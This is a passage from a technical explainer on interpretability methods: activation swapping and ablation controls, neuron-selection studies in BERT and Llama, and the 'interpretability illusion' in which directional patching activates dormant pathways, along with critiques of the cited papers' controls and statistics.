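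All of these changes can produce activations that never occur in normal use. A confound neuron in the running example is near +5 or −5 on every input, so zero is an abnormal value for it, even in case A, where zero is its average. Swapping, also called *activation patching*, gives each unit a value that some real input produced, but the combination with the other units may still be abnormal. Large factors and strong pushes are the riskiest. In the study of false citations, for instance, quadrupling the activations of the title neurons also stopped the model from producing correct author lists.

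To swap along a direction *v* instead of individual neurons, take the activations *x_A* and *x_B* of two inputs and replace *x_B* with

*x_B* + (*v*·*x_A* − *v*·*x_B*) *v*.

This gives the second input the first one's coordinate along *v* and changes nothing perpendicular to *v*.

### How a confound passes these tests

To intervene in the running example, we need a later computation that uses the neurons. Suppose the concept is whether a request is harmful and the confound is whether it is rude. The next layer averages the five concept neurons to get a harm signal and the 400 confound neurons to get a rudeness signal. The model refuses more often when either signal is high.

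The table shows how far each intervention moves the two signals, as a percentage of the normal gap between harmful and harmless requests or between rude and polite ones. The direction in the last four rows is the difference in means from case B, where 80% of the harmful requests and 20% of the harmless ones are rude. The figures ignore sampling noise.

| Intervention | Harm signal | Rudeness signal |
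|---|---|---|
| Swap the five concept neurons, inputs differ in both properties | 100% | 0% |
| Swap the 400 confound neurons, inputs differ in both properties | 0% | 100% |
| Add the difference in means | 100% | 60% |
| Swap along its direction, inputs differ in both properties | 167% | 100% |
| Swap along its direction, inputs differ only in rudeness | 167% | 100% |
| Swap along its direction, inputs differ only in harm | 0% | 0% |

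Swapping the confound neurons changes how often the model refuses because these neurons encode rudeness. A researcher who counts only refusals would wrongly conclude that they encode harm. To detect the mistake, the researcher also has to measure something that depends only on rudeness, such as how often the model comments on the user's tone. The steering vectors built from examples on one topic had the same problem because they also pushed the text towards that topic.

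The last two rows suggest another check, which is to swap the direction's coordinate between inputs that differ in only one property. This shows which property sets the size of the push. The direction consists almost entirely of the confound, rudeness, so its coordinate hardly differs between two requests that are equally rude but differ in harmfulness, and swapping it does nothing. Swapping it between a rude request and a polite one moves the harm signal too, even though the two are equally harmful.

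### Controls

Random units are the usual control, but they should match the selected ones in layer, typical activation and, if possible, the gap between the class averages. Otherwise the selected units may have a larger effect only because the intervention changes them more. The researcher should then directly test the difference between the effects of the selected and random units, which the hallucination study didn't do.

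A second control is to change units that correlate with the selected ones. If this has the same effect, the selected set isn't unique. Removing both groups together also helps, because a small effect from removing a few units doesn't show that they don't matter. In the running example, setting five of the 400 confound neurons to zero reduces the rudeness signal by only 1.25%, while setting all 400 to zero removes it.

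Off-target measures show whether an intervention damaged the model in general. In *RACE*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ranked neurons by how consistently they contribute to their layer's output on a set of coding problems. They set the top five feed-forward neurons in every layer of Qwen3-4B to zero, then repeated the edit using other rankings for comparison. The table gives accuracy in percent.

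| Ranking | Code (MBPP+) | Code (HumanEval+) | Mathematics (MATH-500) | General knowledge (MMLU-Redux) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No neurons changed | 82.3 | 83.5 | 94.4 | 81.4 |
| Gradient times activation | 10.3 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 15.3 |
| Average activation | 81.8 | 3.7 | 93.4 | 81.2 |
| RACE | 74.3 | 0.0 | 92.8 | 81.8 |

The edit based on the gradient ranking harmed the model's coding, but it also destroyed its mathematics and most of its general knowledge, so the code results alone would be misleading. The RACE ranking looks far more specific, although its edit oddly cut the score to zero on HumanEval+ and only to 74% on the other code benchmark. That edit may have broken something particular to HumanEval+, such as the form of the answer, rather than the ability to program.

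Larger edits are also less specific. Without filtering, removing ten or more neurons per layer severely degraded the model's output overall. Wang and colleagues therefore excluded neurons that also ranked highly on general Wikipedia text, then set the top 1% of the remaining feed-forward neurons in each layer to zero. Accuracy fell to 3% and 1% on the code benchmarks and stayed at 82% on general knowledge, but it also fell by 9 points on MATH-500 and 12 on another mathematics benchmark. Whether a researcher classifies these neurons as coding neurons or formal reasoning neurons therefore depends on which other tasks they test.

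### Neurons that detect machine-written text

Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, tested a selection with both swapping and ablation (setting units to a fixed value). For each of six text generators, including GPT-4 and GPT-2, they took 3,750 machine-written and 3,750 human-written texts. They ran the texts through BERT without retraining it and recorded the activations of each text's first token at all 12 layers, which gives 9,216 coordinates. They call these coordinates neurons, although the coordinates are part of the residual stream.

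They then trained two probes in each of 15 cross-validation runs. An L1 probe selected 53 to 92 neurons, and a ridge probe on all 9,216 served as a fixed detector, with average accuracies from 90.5% to 98.8%. Between 45 and 62 neurons per generator were selected in at least 80% of the runs. A new probe trained on only those neurons reached 86.5% to 97.2%, so they hold most of the information needed for detection.

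In the swap test, Blicharz and Grunwald replaced the selected neurons' values in human texts with their values from machine-written texts in the same domain, such as news or book passages. This changed the detector's verdict to "machine-written" for 1.1% to 8.2% of the texts, depending on the generator, compared with 0.1% to 0.8% when they swapped equally many random neurons. Swapping in the opposite direction changed the verdict to "human" for 0.7% to 5.7% of the texts, again 7 to 12 times the rates for random neurons.

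The ablation test set the selected neurons to their training averages. The detector lost only 0.03 to 0.11 percentage points of accuracy for five of the generators and 1.06 points for the sixth, Cohere. Each test fold has 1,500 texts, so a loss of 0.03 points is less than one text.

Blicharz and Grunwald also compared L1 selection with a ranking of single neurons. They scored each neuron by its own AUROC and kept those above 0.7 or below 0.3 that passed a strict significance test. In the table, overlap is the Jaccard similarity of the two lists.

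| Generator | Neurons, L1 | Neurons, single-neuron AUROC | Overlap | Accuracy loss, L1 (points) | Accuracy loss, AUROC (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 74 | 491 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 1.02 |
| GPT-2 | 85 | 86 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| MPT | 61 | 784 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 6.90 |
| Mistral | 58 | 238 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| LLaMA | 64 | 308 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Cohere | 72 | 38 | 0.19 | 1.06 | 0.28 |

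Excluding GPT-2 and Cohere, the L1 lists are much shorter than the AUROC lists, and the detector loses 0.03 to 0.11 points with them, compared with 0.52 to 6.90 with the AUROC lists. Blicharz and Grunwald count this in favour of L1, which they say performs as well or better with far fewer neurons. Their appendix says the test kept only the selected neurons and ablated the rest, in which case the smaller losses would support their conclusion. But the L1 losses are identical to those the main text reports for ablating the selected neurons themselves. When they did ablate everything except the stable neurons, their figures imply that the detector lost about 2 to 8 points.

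The small losses therefore most likely mean that the detector barely depends on the L1 neurons. The larger losses for the AUROC lists would then be evidence that those neurons matter more, but those lists are also 4 to 13 times as long, so a fair comparison would need lists of equal length.

The low overlap is also misleading. Blicharz and Grunwald conclude that the two methods choose largely different neurons, but when L1 selects 74 neurons and AUROC selects 491, the Jaccard similarity can be at most 0.15. The observed 0.13 means that about 64 of the 74 L1 neurons were also on the AUROC list. For MPT, Mistral and LLaMA, about two-thirds to 70% of the L1 neurons were. The methods clearly disagree only for GPT-2, where the two lists are equally long and share about 15 neurons.

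A near-zero loss after ablating L1-selected neurons fits L1's tendency to pick only a few neurons from each correlated group, because the detector can still use the rest. The AUROC ranking selects most of a group at once, so ablating its selection hurts the detector more. A near-zero loss therefore shows that the detector doesn't depend on the particular neurons L1 selected, but they may still carry the signal.

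Nor do the experiments show whether BERT uses the neurons. Blicharz and Grunwald edited stored activations and passed them straight to the detector, so a change at layer 3 never reached layer 4. For a linear detector with weights *w*, swapping a set of neurons changes the score by exactly

Σ_j *w_j* (*x'_j* − *x_j*),

where *x'_j* is the new value of neuron *j* and the sum runs over the swapped neurons. The weights and the activations already contain this information. The selected neurons would also be expected to beat random ones, because L1 selection favours neurons that differ between the classes. Neurons from the AUROC list would have been a harder control.

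### Personality concepts in probes and in generated text

A language model's own output is a stronger test than a probe's prediction. Harada and Hamada (2026) measured both in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, using a personality questionnaire whose 60 statements each belong to one of five traits, such as Extraversion or Agreeableness. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct to name each statement's trait and trained linear probes to predict it from the activations.

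For each trait, they ranked feed-forward neurons by how well each neuron's activation placed that trait's statements above the others. They raised each of the top 30% of neurons for a target trait to the 99th percentile of its activations on that trait's statements. In some runs they also lowered each of the neurons for the true trait to the 1st percentile of its activations on the other traits' statements. They counted how often the answer changed to the target trait and how often it changed to some other wrong trait, which they call *spillover*.

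Raising and lowering neurons together at layer 16, where the probe was most accurate, moved the probe's answer to the target in more than 80% of trials for some traits, with little spillover. Raising neurons caused most of this shift. Lowering neurons mainly moved the answer to traits other than the target.

The model's own answers were harder to control than the probe. When Harada and Hamada changed 30% of the neurons in the whole model, the target rate reached at most about 50%. Extraversion was the easiest trait to produce. For Agreeableness and Negative Emotionality, spillover was about as common as success, and the answer often became Extraversion. Changing neurons at layer 16 alone almost fully controlled the probe for some traits, but its success rate on generated answers was close to zero.

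Harada and Hamada suggest that distributed processing elsewhere in the model counteracts the edit. Another possibility is that the model never relied on much of what the probe detects. Statements about the same trait share vocabulary, and there are only 60 of them, so many neurons will separate the traits by wording or by chance. Pushing thousands of these neurons to their extremes would shift the output of a probe trained on the same statements, even if the model doesn't use those neurons.

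The paper links the drift towards Extraversion to neurons that this trait shares with the others, but it describes no control with random neurons. If changing a random 30% of neurons also produced "Extraversion", then Extraversion would more likely be the answer that a disrupted model falls back on.

### The patching illusion

Even when a swap along a direction changes the model's own output as intended, the result can mislead. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that such a swap can work by activating a route through the network that is inactive on normal inputs, which they call an *interpretability illusion*.

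This happens when the direction is the sum of two unrelated parts. One part is *causally disconnected*, meaning that it differs between the two inputs but no later layer responds to it. The other is *dormant*, meaning that it can change the output but hardly varies on normal inputs. The difference between the inputs along the disconnected part determines how far the activations are pushed, and the push also moves them along the dormant part. Rudeness moved the harm signal in the running example for the same reason.

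Their smallest example has one input *x* and three hidden neurons with the values (*x*, 0, *x*). The output is the third neuron minus twice the second, so it equals *x*. The first neuron has no effect and the second is always zero, so the third alone determines the output. Suppose we take the component along (1, −1, 0)/√2, a direction that ignores the third neuron, from a run with input 3 and substitute it into a run with input 1. The hidden values become (2, −1, 1) and the output is 1 + 2 = 3, as it would be for an input of 3. Someone who saw only the output would conclude that the first two neurons carry the input to the output.

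Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small. The model had to finish a sentence that mentions two people, such as Mary and John, and then has John hand something to someone. The correct next word is "Mary". Earlier work had found that the model uses the order of the two names. Makelov and colleagues used DAS, the gradient-based search for directions that change the output, to find one direction for the order in a feed-forward layer and one in the residual stream. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. At 100% the preference disappears, and above 100% the model prefers the wrong name on average.

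| What they swapped | Feed-forward layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations | −8% | 123.6% |

Removing the disconnected part of the feed-forward layer's direction eliminated most of the direction's effect, although that part has no effect by itself. Swapping the whole layer's activations made the model slightly more confident in the correct name, so the layer doesn't normally encode the order of the names. The residual stream's direction passed both checks.

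Feed-forward layers are prone to the illusion because they typically have four times as many neurons as the residual stream has coordinates, so at least three-quarters of their dimensions are disconnected. When Makelov and colleagues gave the layer random weights, DAS found a direction with an even stronger effect. They recommend searching in the residual stream, which every later layer reads from. This advice conflicts with the usual reason for studying feed-forward neurons, which is that single neurons there are more likely to be meaningful.

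Swapping individual neurons carries the same risk. Suppose two neurons always rise and fall together and their effects on the output cancel. Swapping only one of them would change the output. A researcher who selects only one, as L1 selection tends to do, would therefore see a clear effect that the network never produces on its own. Swapping the whole layer would reveal the problem.

### Small datasets and later work

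Makelov and colleagues suggest that the illusion is strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. Suppose the 4,000 neurons of the running example feed a residual stream with 1,000 coordinates. At least 3,000 dimensions are then disconnected, and Cover's result implies that for any labelling of the 200 examples, some direction within those dimensions separates the labels. The search can therefore always find a disconnected direction that fits the labels, whether or not that direction is related to the concept.

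Their experiment on factual recall was an extreme case, because they fitted a separate direction to each of 40 pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL. Swapping the activation along the fitted direction usually changed the recalled fact, such as the city where a landmark stands. Removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminated this effect, and swapping the whole layer's activations had almost no effect.

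Testing on new examples exposes a direction that separates the classes only by chance, but not one whose disconnected part really varies with the concept. In the name task, the illusion appeared on names and sentence templates absent from training, and training on more than a few hundred pairs left the results essentially unchanged.

Researchers have since disagreed about what counts as an illusion. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) recounts that Wu and colleagues disputed how common such illusions are in practice, and they have also argued that these effects can be meaningful. A longer version of the original paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), had already conceded that the distinction between illusory and faithful directions is artificial in the three-neuron example, because rotating the hidden layer turns the illusory direction into the faithful one.

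*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) questions the comparison with a whole-layer swap. In GPT-2, the direction that Makelov and colleagues accepted as faithful also had a larger effect than swapping the entire residual stream, 140.7% against 123.6%. In the three-neuron example, the illusory swap has the same effect as swapping everything, so the comparison would not detect it. Removing the disconnected part would still detect it, because only the second neuron remains, and it is zero on every input. The paper also cites a 2025 result that tests of this kind become vacuous without limits on how researchers map a network's activations to an explanation.

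Interventions other than DAS can have the same problem. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range, and constructs cases where this activates hidden pathways while the output still seems to confirm the hypothesis. To measure how well a check catches such cases, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* adds pathways to real models so that the misleading interventions are known in advance. The added pathways have no effect on the benchmark prompts.

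One practical check is in *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score outputs during training. It estimates the mean μ and covariance Σ of normal activations and flags an edited activation *a* if its distance

√((*a* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*a* − μ))

exceeds 2. It treats a flagged edit as harmful if it changes the output by at least 10% of the original difference between the two inputs. With the formula as written, an ordinary activation in 4,000 dimensions has a distance of about 63, so the threshold has to grow with the number of dimensions.

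*Whose Effect Is It?* points out that checking only the size of the edit would miss the illusion, because a swap along a direction never moves the activations further than the distance between the two inputs' activations. Removing the disconnected part is the more direct test, and for a feed-forward layer it requires only the layer's output weights.
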